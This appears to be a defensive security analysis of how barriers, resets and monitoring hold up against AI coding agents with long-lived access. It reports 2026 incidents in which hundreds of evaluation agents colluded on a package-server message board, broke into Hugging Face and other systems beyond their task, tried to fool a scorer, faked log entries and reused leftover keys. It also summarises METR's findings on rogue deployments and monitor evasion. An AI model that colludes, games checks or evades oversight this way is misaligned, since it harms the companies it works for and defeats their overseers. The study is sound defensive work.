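| Medicare portal | None beyond the public site | About an hour on 19 June | 1 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
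| Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached | | From April | | | | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini | | May | | | | September |

The public date for the package server is the date of a conference presentation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the agents' message board in that presentation.

We can learn little about detection from the last two rows. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, and in September Google confirmed a May incident that involved Gemini. A company must notice an incident before disclosing it, so these dates put an upper limit of about four or five months on D, but D could be as short as a single day. Similarly, 20 July is the date OpenAI posted about pausing internal use of a long-horizon model, one meant for long tasks, not the date of the first sign of trouble.

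The ordinary model of an attacker as a burglar fits the Hugging Face and Medicare portal cases fairly well. At Hugging Face, the first leak of internal data came about 19 hours after an agent posted the exposed credentials. If the attack began with that post, P was about 19 hours for that data, while D + R, measured to the last recorded action, was about 77 hours. Schwartau's condition failed, but it could be applied because the attack had a beginning and an end. The exposed credentials complicate this slightly because they let the agents in as if they were ordinary users, but the agents were still outsiders.

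Only the package server in this record resembles the company with a coding agent. OpenAI gave the agents a reason to use the server and credentials for it, so P was 0 for everything those credentials covered, including the message board. To get administrator rights, the agents had to break a further barrier.

Even this case differs from a company's everyday use of agents. The agents were in training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. These results are preliminary and favour OpenAI's own product, but they are still a good reason not to use the July incident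 to estimate how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

### Access, time and copies in practice

#### What lasted between runs

Standing access made the message board possible, but no single agent kept its access for months. The agents worked in short-lived sandboxes, and a large share of those attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same time early on 12 July. The investigators couldn't explain why. Keys and code from the agents' earlier activity remained, however, and on 19 July agents running a different model in a separate evaluation found them and used them to regain administrator rights on the package server.

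An operator who measured undetected working time separately for each instance would have restarted the count with every new agent. The relevant measure was the total time for the server, where the agents' work accumulated. This resembles the watchman's half-drilled hole, except that a different agent took over each time and found a note explaining where to continue.

Withdrawing the shared credential in early July was sensible and raised P above 0 for new runs, but agents that could find new weaknesses got through the repaired server within two days. Removing an agent's insider access makes it an outsider, so the protection this adds depends on how well the agent can break in from outside.

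#### Whether hundreds of copies helped

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best evidence so far on parallel copies. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and mainly investigated the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's evaluations had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

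The evaluation asked each of these agents to attack a program through one specified weakness, but most of them were given a program in which that weakness couldn't be exploited. The agents therefore looked for a way to get a passing score without solving the task. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

The agents divided the labour to some extent. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work.

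That doesn't show that 700 agents did 700 times the work, or even 20 times. METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. The 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered average only about 25 for each of the 700 agents, so many of them may have contributed little to the intrusion itself. By 13 July, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer. The agents were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had never put into use.

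The evidence on collusion is stronger. More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began quickly joined in, whereas somebody would almost certainly report an employee who tried to recruit that many colleagues. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task, and they joined largely because they thought it would help the group. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the same research model.

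The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board and were using it to cheat. Of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched, at most about 6% posted there, and the rest may never have found it. The figure is therefore good evidence of what copies do once they share a purpose and a place to talk, but not of how many would look for such a place.

METR had to use AI agents for most of the reading because each transcript ran to millions of tokens (units of text). It warns that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. To check its coverage, METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that it had transcripts from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The counts are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of what the agents were thinking.

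#### Whether anybody hid for months

The documented cases were short or scattered episodes that were noticed late, whereas the median fraud in ACFE's survey was something a person kept doing and covering up for 12 months. The longest period of activity was on the package server, where 69 days passed between the first note and OpenAI's dismantling of the message board on 20 July. Many different agents were responsible, in separate and sometimes unrelated runs, and there is no sign that they followed a single plan throughout. The Medicare breach happened in one early morning and took up to 54 days to find.

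When the agents practised deception, their target was the automated scorer. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small tests. Where agents gave a reason, it was always to fool the scorer and never people. OpenAI, which looked at a longer period, likewise reports little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

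A late search of the logs is reliable only if the logs haven't been altered. OpenAI could find the Medicare breach in August because the records from June still existed and were accurate. An employer who suspects a human insider may also have emails and access logs from months back, but these usually show much less of what the person did than a full transcript shows of what an agent did. METR saw no case of an agent successfully changing its transcript after the fact, but it couldn't rule this out. By 19 July, after the period METR examined, agents had broken further into OpenAI's systems.

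The record also contains only incidents that somebody found. The agents on the package server crashed it, and those of 19 July set off an alarm with unusual requests. An agent that did a little each day and took care to look normal would be much less likely to appear in a table like the one above. The cases therefore show that even noisy activity can go on for weeks without anybody stopping it, but they don't rule out quiet activity that nobody has noticed.

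### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined what agents inside AI companies could get away with if they tried. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

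METR looked for rogue deployments, its term for sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation by the company or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

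The agents' main weakness was stealth. They could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they did much worse when a task required strategic judgement or anticipating what an opponent would notice. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and put together 16 strategies for evading the company's monitoring that worked and 16 that didn't. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

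Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but he estimated that a model acting against the company would be caught within days, or at most weeks, because doing anything significant takes many actions. The assumption of a constant detection rate per hour of work rests on the same reasoning. METR adds that the monitors would have caught Rein almost at once if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. A model's closest equivalent to those notes is its written reasoning, which a company can monitor.

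His estimate was about Anthropic, but OpenAI's experience two months later provides a check on it. Somebody at OpenAI saw the message board within two weeks, so the estimate was about right for how long it would take to notice the agents' activity, but it was far too optimistic about how long it would take to stop it. These agents weren't trying to hide from people, and a model that was would presumably have taken longer to find.

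The July incident also bears on METR's finding about active investigations. When OpenAI mobilised the whole company on 20 July, its responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts within hours. By 23 July they reported that every workload involving that family of models was shut down, though they found and stopped one more version on 29 July. This fits METR's conclusion. But OpenAI had also investigated on 27 June and 5 July, and neither investigation led it to stop the evaluations for more than a couple of days. An active investigation seems to protect a company only if the investigators understand what kind of thing they are looking at. (The agents weren't strictly a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had launched them itself. People knew that they were running and didn't know what they were doing.)

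METR discloses how relying on the companies' cooperation limited its report. Any participant could withdraw unannounced before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company began and dropped out. Participants could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged this only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which is an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

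None of this gives much reason to doubt METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since the companies would hardly have pushed METR towards it. The reassuring half of METR's conclusions deserves more caution because it depends more on what the companies chose to share and goes out of date. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. The assessment period had ended eight weeks before the first note appeared on OpenAI's package server.

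## Which barriers keep their value against unlimited working time

The agents that broke back into OpenAI's package server on 19 July used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. Without these, they would have had to find another way in. A barrier's strength against an attacker with unlimited working time depends largely on how much of the attacker's progress survives from one session to the next.

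| Progress between sessions | Physical example | Digital example | When the barrier falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lasts | A partly cut wall | A growing map of a company's network | When undetected working time reaches the rating, P |
| There is none to keep | Trying a back door every night in case somebody forgot to lock it | Guessing a login code that changes every 30 seconds | By time t, with probability 1 − e^(−ht) |
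| The attempts run out | A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs | An account that locks after ten wrong passwords | With probability k/N, for k attempts at N equally likely codes |
| It is always negligible | A lock with twenty ten-digit dials | A 128-bit encryption key | Not within any realistic time, if the attacker has to search |
| A reset wipes it out | A lock whose owner changes the combination | A server that the company rebuilds from a clean copy | When the attacker can finish between two resets |

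Unlimited working time eventually defeats the barriers in the first two rows. The others can hold indefinitely, but only under conditions that are easy to miss.

### Progress that lasts

A partly cut wall stays cut from night to night, like the night watchman's half-drilled hole, and an agent's map of a company's network lasts in the same way. If the work can be divided among n instances that each spend w hours a day on it, the barrier falls after D undetected days once

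n × w × D ≥ P.

This is how the customer database fell on the tenth day to one instance working 72 minutes a day.

An attacker's progress against a digital system often decays, which helps the defender. Suppose an agent maps 2% of a network each week, while routine changes make 5% of its existing map out of date. The map stops growing at 40% of the network, because the agent then loses 2% of the network a week, as much as it gains. This agent will never have the complete map that some attacks need. But three instances could together map 6% a week and would finish in about eight months.

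### Attacks without progress

Some attacks depend on luck, and earlier attempts don't improve the odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attacker makes a attempts an hour, the rate of success is h = a × p, and the chance of success within t hours is

1 − e^(−ht).

Suppose an agent guesses a six-digit login code ten times an hour, and the code changes so often that ruling out old guesses is pointless. Then h is 0.00001 per hour. Over a year of guessing around the clock, the agent has an 8% chance of getting in. If a hundred instances each guessed at that rate for a year, the chance that at least one would get in is more than 99.9%.

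A changing code with a million possible values can't be rated in hours, because the first guess is as likely to work as the millionth. Wrong guesses don't help an agent narrow down the code, but this only doubles the work. The agent needs a million guesses on average, compared with 500,000 for a fixed code if it keeps a list of its guesses.

What can hold indefinitely is the barrier together with a monitor. If the company notices one wrong guess in 10,000 and then stops the attack, the chance that the attacker succeeds first is

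p / (p + q) = 0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%,

where q is the chance that the company notices a given guess. Neither the length of the attack nor the number of copies appears in this formula. It does assume that the monitor has no blind spots and that noticing one guess is enough to stop every copy.

### Limits on the number of attempts

A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs gives a thief three chances in 10,000 of guessing the PIN. Waiting a year between attempts would not improve his odds. In theory, an attempt limit is the only common barrier whose strength does not depend on time.

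The figure of 0.03% holds only if people choose PINs at random. Many use birthdays, so a thief who has the victim's driving licence has better odds.

Many limits also expire, so they only slow an attacker down. Suppose a lock with a four-digit code stops accepting codes for 15 minutes after five wrong attempts. That allows 20 attempts an hour, so an attacker can try all 10,000 codes in 500 hours, or about three weeks. A burglar would give up, but an agent that runs for months would not need to.

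A similar problem arises when a correct login resets the count of wrong codes. If an account locks after ten wrong codes in a row and its owner logs in every working day, an attacker can make nine attempts a day and never lock it. Over 250 working days that comes to 2,250 attempts, or more than a fifth of all four-digit codes.

A limit that only a person can lift avoids both problems, because somebody has to look at the account before the attacker gets more attempts. But anyone can lock the owner out by entering wrong codes on purpose.

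### Searches that would take too long

A 128-bit key is one of 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose a million instances each try a trillion keys a second, which makes 10^18 a second in total. The time to try them all is

3.4 × 10^38 / 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds,

or about 10.8 trillion years. On average the attacker would find the key halfway through, after 5.4 trillion. If the attacker's speed doubled every year, the full search would still take about 43 years.

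The calculation covers only an attacker who tries one key after another. The lock with twenty dials would take about three trillion years to search at one combination a second, but anyone with bolt cutters could cut it off in a minute. A software mistake can also shorten the attack. If it limits a program to 2^32 possible keys, one of those million instances would try them all in about four thousandths of a second.

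An attacker can also steal the key. In *FlipIt* (2013), van Dijk, Juels and colleagues argue that designers should assume attackers will repeatedly take complete control of their systems and steal cryptographic keys each time. A coding agent that needs the key for its work doesn't have to steal it, because it already has access.

### Resets that wipe out progress

Defenders usually respond to a stolen key by replacing it. This is a kind of reset, which returns a system to a state the defender believes is safe. *PoolFlip* (2025), a simulated environment for training software to defend computer systems, lists removing malware, patching a system, changing credentials and restoring a machine as examples.

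If the company resets a barrier every T days, the attacker has to do all the work within one interval. The barrier holds if

n × w × T < P.

The agent that spends 72 minutes a day on the 12-hour database would fail if the company reset the database at least every nine days. Ten such instances that divided the work perfectly would need one day, so the company would have to reset it more than once a day. If 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, that part alone takes 36 minutes, so a reset every half-hour would stop any number of instances, even if they worked continuously.

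D and R don't appear in the condition because a company that resets on a schedule doesn't have to notice the attack first. A blind spot in its monitoring therefore doesn't matter, which is the main advantage of scheduled resets against an attacker who may go unnoticed for a year.

The condition works for an attack such as cutting through a wall, where success comes only at the end. It is too optimistic for a search, where the attacker may be lucky early. Chiasson and van Oorschot tried to quantify the benefit of regular password changes in *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, and a simple case shows why that benefit can be small. Suppose an attacker can try a tenth of all possible passwords between two changes. If the password never changed, he would be certain to find it within ten intervals. Each change makes him start over, but he still has a one-in-ten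 chance in every interval, so his chance of success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, after ten intervals and 88% after twenty.

#### FlipIt

A defender who resets a system also has to expect the attacker to come back. Van Dijk and colleagues treat this contest as a game between two players, a defender and an attacker, who compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, which costs something. For the defender, a move is a reset. Neither player sees the other's moves, and each finds out who was in control only by moving. A player's net benefit is

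share of time in control − (cost of a move / time between moves).

Costs are in units of time, so a move with a cost of ten days is worth making only if it brings at least ten days of control.

Suppose the defender resets at regular intervals of T days, and the attacker, who can't see the resets, attacks less often than that. Each attack lands at a random point between two resets and gives the attacker control for T/2 days on average. If an attack costs k days, it loses him more than it gains whenever

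T < 2k.

A defender who resets faster than this can make a rational attacker give up altogether.

Attackers can often tell when a reset has happened, for example by trying a stolen password. An attacker who learns the schedule can strike just after each reset and keep control for nearly the whole interval, so the defender has to reset twice as often, with T < k. The defender can instead reset at random times. If the chance of a reset is the same at every moment, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next.

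The table applies their formulas to an attack that costs 10 days and a reset that costs 1.

| Resets | Attacker sees past resets | Attacker's best reply | Defender in control | Defender's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 18 days | No | Give up | 100% | 94% |
| Every 18 days | Yes | Attack just after each reset | About 0% | −6% |
| At random, 18 days apart on average | Yes | Attack about every 34 days | 55% | 49% |
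| Every 9 days | Yes | Give up | 100% | 89% |

With the same number of resets, a defender can have full control or almost none, depending on what the attacker can see. Van Dijk and colleagues also simulated a mixed schedule in which the defender waits for a fixed time after each reset and then for a random time. This did better than purely random resets, raising the defender's net benefit from 0.50 to 0.72 when an attack cost twice as much as a reset.

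Relative cost matters even more than timing. If both players move at regular intervals and neither sees the other's moves, the player whose moves cost more gets a net benefit of zero. With the costs in the table, the defender resets every 20 days, the attacker attacks every 200, and the defender is in control 95% of the time. If the costs were swapped, the attacker would be in control 95% of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend lowering the cost of resets, for instance by running servers as virtual machines, because replacing one with a clean copy is far easier than rebuilding a physical server.

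These results only partly apply to AI agents. An attacker in FlipIt gives up because of the cost, but an agent that has misread a ticket, or is following an instruction hidden in one, may not consider the cost. Takeovers in FlipIt are also instantaneous, so nothing in the game corresponds to P. For an agent that can't be deterred, the safer rule is still to reset before it could finish the work.

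The payoff also suits only some kinds of harm. Van Dijk and colleagues apply the game to attackers who want lasting control rather than to those with a single mission. A company that controls its customer database 95% of the time may still lose every record during the other 5%, and a later reset won't undo that loss.

#### Resets that wait for a check

Many companies reset a system only after finding something wrong with it. Farhang and Grossklags model this in a game built around P, D and R. The attacker starts a new attack every A days, while the defender checks every C days and resets only after a check finds a takeover. As in FlipIt, each player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the cost of moves, but the defender's checks and resets have separate costs.

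When the defender checks often compared with the attacks, each takeover lasts C/2 + D + R days on average, as we saw earlier. More frequent checks shorten C/2 but cost more. If a check costs c days, the best interval is

C = √(2 × c × A).

Suppose the attacker attacks every 100 days, P is 3 days, D is 5 and R is 2, a check counts as half a day lost and a reset as 2 days lost. The best interval between checks is √(2 × 0.5 × 100), or 10 days. Each takeover lasts 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 days, so the defender is in control 88% of the time. Checks subtract 5 percentage points and resets 2, which leaves a payoff of 81%. Checking every 20 days would leave about 79%, and every 40 days about 70%. The payoff changes fairly little near the best interval, so a company that can only guess at the attacker's schedule doesn't lose much by being somewhat wrong.

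The best interval doesn't depend on P, D or R, as long as it stays within the range where the formula applies. D and R still affect how long the attacker stays in control. If the company cut D from 5 days to 1, it would be in control 92% of the time.

The opposite holds when checks are rare. If C is longer than A + P + D + R, the defender's share of control is

(A/2 + P) / C,

and D and R drop out, because the attacker soon takes the system back after each reset. With an attack every 20 days, a check every 60 and a P of 3 days, the defender is in control 22% of the time. Doubling P raises that to 27%. A stronger barrier is therefore worth most to a company that seldom looks, although in this example it would gain far more by looking more often.

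Farhang and Grossklags also calculate an equilibrium, a pair of schedules that neither player would want to change. In their example, the attacker attacks every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9. This schedule is a poor guide to how often anyone should check. By their own formulas, the defender is in control about 36% of the time, but checks and resets subtract the equivalent of 52%, leaving a payoff of −16%. A defender who never checked would get zero, so the pair is an equilibrium only if something stops the defender from checking less often.

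A larger weakness of this approach is that an attacker the check misses also avoids the reset. Scheduled resets waste more effort when nothing is wrong, but they remove attackers nobody has noticed.

### Hard cases

#### A reset that leaves the agent's access in place

If the company changes its cloud account password every week, an outsider who stole the old password is locked out, but the coding agent receives the new one because it needs the account for its work. In FlipIt's terms, the agent's attack cost k is 0, so no reset interval can be shorter than 2k.

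Jiao, Chen and Hong (2025), in *BG-FlipIn*, extended FlipIt to cover such a case. Their insider doesn't compete for control of the resource. He takes or leaks a share of it while the defender is in control, and a reset doesn't affect him. If x is the defender's share of control and g is the share that the insider takes, the defender's net benefit is

x × (1 − g) − the cost of resets.

Resetting more often can raise x, but it can't reduce g. With the earlier costs of 10 days for an attack and 1 day for a reset, a careless insider who leaks 20% of the resource lowers the defender's net benefit from 90% to 70%. The best reset interval stays at 20 days, but the outside attacker attacks every 160 days instead of every 200. Only narrowing what the insider can reach would recover the lost 20%.

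In the model, a malicious insider steals only from what the defender controls, so he may lose interest if outside attackers control more of it. Jiao and colleagues show that a defender can therefore end up better off when resets become more expensive. They explain this strange result as deterrence, but few companies would want to deter an insider by letting outside attackers control more of their systems.

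Resets are still useful against the agent at barriers its permissions don't let it pass. For example, if the agent has no access to the database, changing the database password erases any progress it has made in guessing the old one.

#### Notes that survive a reset

A reset erases only the progress stored in the system that is reset. Suppose that, of the 12 hours needed to break into the database, five go into finding a method and seven into carrying it out. The company resets the database every week, and the agent works on it for 72 minutes a day, or 8.4 hours a week. If the agent has to start over after each reset, the barrier holds, because 8.4 hours is less than 12. But if the agent keeps its notes somewhere else, it needs only seven hours in the second week and gets in on the sixth day of that week.

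The condition for a reset therefore has to use only the part of the work that the attacker must repeat:

n × w × T < the part of P that the reset wipes out.

For this agent, the company would have to reset the database at least every five days.

Like the attacker's notes, the method of attack often remains valid after a reset. If a company rebuilds a server from a clean copy of software with an unfixed flaw, the new server has the same flaw. Van Dijk and colleagues describe a version of FlipIt in which the defender can either patch a machine or reinstall its software. Patching is cheaper, but it doesn't remove an attacker who got in through a flaw that nobody else knew about. Password changes have a similar weakness because many people change only a digit or two, which makes the old password a good clue to the new one.

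With an AI agent, the company could try to wipe the notes too. But deleting all the files and messages the agent works from would stop it from doing its job, and deleting only the suspicious ones requires somebody to recognise them.

#### A lock-out for each account

The effect of an attempt limit depends on what the company counts. Suppose the limit is ten wrong attempts at a random four-digit code, and a thousand instances take part in the attack.

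If the company counts attempts at the account under attack, the thousand instances get ten attempts in total and have a 0.1% chance of success, which adding more instances doesn't raise. If it counts attempts made from each instance's own account, they get 10,000 attempts, enough to try every code once if they share a list of codes.

Counting at the account under attack is therefore much better, but it protects only that account. If the company has a thousand accounts with codes of their own, the instances can make ten attempts at each. The chance that they get into at least one is

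1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker can reach with one account. *FlipThem* (2014) similarly extends FlipIt to several resources because real systems usually offer an attacker more than one target. The lock-out is still an excellent barrier if the attacker needs all thousand accounts, but a weak one if any single account opens the customer database. In that case, adding staff weakens it further because each new account is another way in.

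The company could instead set one limit for all accounts together, say 100 wrong codes a day. The thousand instances would then have about a 1% chance of guessing a correct code on the first day, but about a 97% chance over a year of daily attempts. To prevent that, the lockout would have to last until somebody had investigated, and one faulty instance could lock out the whole company in the meantime.

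## How protection can be rated when there is no attack window

Minutes of resistance are of little use to a company assessing a coding agent that stays logged in all year, but people also rate protection in other ways. Evaluators of IT products score the difficulty of an attack in points. Nuclear regulators set a deadline for a plant to notice a loss. METR assessed whole AI companies, including how they monitor their own agents.

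### Points for the difficulty of an attack

The Common Criteria evaluation manual (2022) has a table that assigns points to five features of an attack. A higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, including preparation | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, rising to 17 for six months and 19 for longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
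| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity (access needed) | Unlimited 0, under a day 1, under a month 4, a month or more 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Only certain teams at the developer have "sensitive" knowledge, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. An attack that totals up to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and anything more Beyond High. If an attack works, the product resists only attackers below that attack's level.

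Suppose an attack on the customer database takes three weeks and requires ten days of access to the company's cloud account. It also requires an expert, ordinary software, and details of the database known only to one team.

| Factor | Outsider who gets in for ten days | Agent with months of access |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 0 |
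| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 (High) | 10 (Enhanced-Basic) |

The database resists outside attackers up to Moderate, but it resists the agent only up to Basic. The zeros in the last column are an interpretation, based on the fact that the points describe what an attack requires and the agent doesn't have to obtain what the company has already given it. The manual does tell people who write security requirements to go through the table separately for different types of attacker.

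Most of the drop comes from the attacker's knowledge, which ratings for safes already take into account. A Common Criteria score can include up to 11 points for secrecy, which no longer count when the attacker works at the company.

The manual has one more entry for the window of opportunity, "none", for when the attacker can't get enough access to finish. This entry rules out the attack regardless of the points for other factors. One example is a key that changes every week when the attack takes two weeks, and a scheduled reset would have to meet the same condition. Another is a building where patrols would find an intruder before he had the two weeks he needed. According to the manual, the patrol example doesn't apply to a product that people can reach over a network, and a coding agent does all its work over a network.

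Elapsed time is the factor that suits agents least. If the agent spread the same attack over seven months, the attack would score 19 points for time instead of 4, and the total of 25 would be Beyond High. Evaluators can avoid this absurd result by rating the lowest-scoring version of the attack, as the manual requires. But some attacks do take seven months. They are hard for a person, who has to keep up the effort and avoid notice, but much less hard for an agent that will be logged in for that long anyway.

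The 4 points for specialised equipment are also doubtful for an agent. The manual puts hundreds of PCs linked over the internet in this category, but a company that runs hundreds of instances supplies the equivalent itself. If expertise comes with the model, the 6 points for an expert are also hard to justify, and the agent's total would then be 4.

The attack in the manual's worked example scores near the bottom of the scale. Users choose a pass number of at least four digits, with no repeats or simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities at the shortest length. A terminal locks for an hour after six wrong entries, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make 60 attempts an hour and needs about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point, although its own table assigns 1 point for taking a few days and another for easy access. Because each terminal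 locks separately, 42 instances of an AI agent at different terminals could share the search and finish in about an hour on average. This fortyfold increase in speed would lower the score by at most one point.

The manual warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting. It also warns that several weaknesses together can justify a lower rating than each does alone. Except at the extremes, it says, motivation is a poor basis for estimating the probability of an attack. This helps when rating agents, because evaluators can score what an attack would require without deciding whether the agent would try it.

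### A deadline for noticing a loss

For staff who handle nuclear material every day, regulators instead limit how much can go missing before the plant notices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its present approach in 1987. According to the NRC's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting* (1995), the aim is to detect possible losses in time and narrow down where they happened, which helps the plant resolve the alarm and recover the material.

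The rules are in Part 74 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* has the text as of August 2026. They cover most non-reactor sites with at least five "formula kilograms" of the most sensitive material. GovInfo, the US government's publications site, gives 5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% or more as an example.

| Loss of five formula kilograms | Required probability of detection | Deadline, Category IA | Deadline, Category IB |
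|---|---|---|---|
| Abruptly, from material in process | 95% | 3 working days | 7 calendar days |
| In separate items, from a vault | 99% | 30 days | 60 days |
| In separate items, elsewhere in the material access area | 99% | 3 working days | 7 calendar days |

None of these figures involves a wall or a lock, and they apply no matter who took the material. An NRC guide on insider theft notes that discovering a loss quickly may also foil an outsider who has got past the physical protection.

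A plant needs an alarm threshold to meet the 95% figure. The regulations define this, in the definitions that eCFR reproduces, as a quantity that follows from the required probability of detection and the standard deviation of the measurement. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the threshold for a loss of 5 kilograms is

5 − 1.645σ.

If σ is 1 kilogram, the alarm has to sound at an apparent loss of 3.36 kilograms, and a plant that has lost nothing will get a false alarm in about one test in 2,500. If σ is 2 kilograms, the threshold falls to 1.71 kilograms and one test in five gives a false alarm. A plant with poor scales can therefore still nominally reach 95%, but its staff will learn to ignore the alarm. This may be partly why the rules also require the standard error of an inventory to stay below 0.1% of the active inventory, which is roughly the material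 that the plant held or handled during the period.

The five-kilogram rule would not have caught Leonid Smirnov, who took 1.5 kilograms in total, but other parts of the regulation deal with smaller losses. The plant has to investigate any process difference that exceeds both 25 grams and three standard deviations, so a missing 60-gram vial would count if the standard deviation was below 20 grams. It also has to look for trends across its test results and measure the material it discards. Measuring discarded material would have been the biggest obstacle for Smirnov, who hid his thefts inside an assumed 3% loss. The six-monthly inventory might have come too late. A plant has 45 days after the inventory begins to calculate the difference, so a theft could go unnoticed for about seven and a half months, and Smirnov's thefts lasted at most five months.

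Part 74 also requires the plant to resolve an alarm within an approved time or tell the NRC. If the estimated abrupt loss exceeds five formula kilograms, the plant must telephone the NRC within 24 hours and generally suspend the operations concerned until it has completed its planned checks. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, a serious enough alarm on 27 June would have stopped the evaluation before the investigation, and somebody outside the company would have known about the alarm the next day.

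The rules on falsified records require less. The plant's checks must be able to detect falsification by any one employee, or by two colluding employees, one who works in material accounting and one who has responsibilities in both accounting and physical protection. This limit of two colluders suits employees better than it suits instances of one model.

A company could write a similar rule for its customer database, requiring it to detect the copying of 5,000 records, totaled across all accounts and instances, with 95% probability within three working days. The rule still applies when the agent's P is 0. It is harder to check than the nuclear rule because a copied record, unlike a stolen vial, is still there to be counted, so the company has to measure what leaves the database. Money and source code are easier to check, since the company can reconcile its accounts or compare the code with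 the last approved version.

### Scenarios in place of a timeline

A loss rule works for things people can count. For sabotage and multi-step thefts, the IAEA recommends that operators write out scenarios and test their protection against each.

The operator pairs a target with a type of insider, then lists the actions the insider would need to take, where he would take them and which protective measures he would meet. It considers how he could use his access, authority and knowledge to defeat those measures, and whether an event such as an evacuation would give him an opportunity. It then combines the effects of detection, delay and response, using probabilities from performance tests. The operator compares the result with criteria set in advance, usually by the regulator. If the protection does not meet them, the operator improves it and evaluates it again.

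For the coding agent, one scenario might be a harmful change to the billing software. Suppose the company has a 5% chance of noticing when the agent writes the change, 10% when the change goes through testing and 20% when it reaches customers. If these chances are independent, the company notices at some point with probability

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 32%.

But noticing at the last step is too late to prevent the harm. The chance of noticing in time is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, and the company must still act before the release. In the guide, a response counts as an "interruption" only if it comes before the act is complete.

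The guide also counts a non-violent insider as neutralised once someone has identified him. That standard is too lenient for an agent, because its keys and code can stay usable after it has gone, as they did on OpenAI's package server.

According to the guide, operators should also consider how easy an act is, as well as its consequences. Its example is an employee who changes the detection level of a radiation monitor. The change may do little harm by itself but be so easy to make that the operator has to correct the weakness. An agent that could edit the 1,000-record limit in the company's monitor would be a similar case.

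Collusion has too many possible combinations to list, so the guide suggests evaluating the measures that make it difficult, such as compartmentalisation and surveillance. This is also useful for agents, because a company can check whether its instances have somewhere to leave each other messages, without having to imagine everything they might plan there.

The main weakness is that evaluators can only score scenarios they think of. In April 2026, few people would have written a scenario in which hundreds of agents used a package server as a message board.

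### Periodic assessment of a whole organisation

METR called its assessment of the four AI companies "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to be repeated periodically, not at each public release. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the July attack, so tests tied to releases would have missed it.

A test of a model can show that it can break into a server, but not how many copies the company runs, what credentials they have or whether anybody reads their logs. A test of the server doesn't show what the model can do. Neither test would have shown how OpenAI's responders would treat an alarm. An assessment of the whole company can at least put these facts together.

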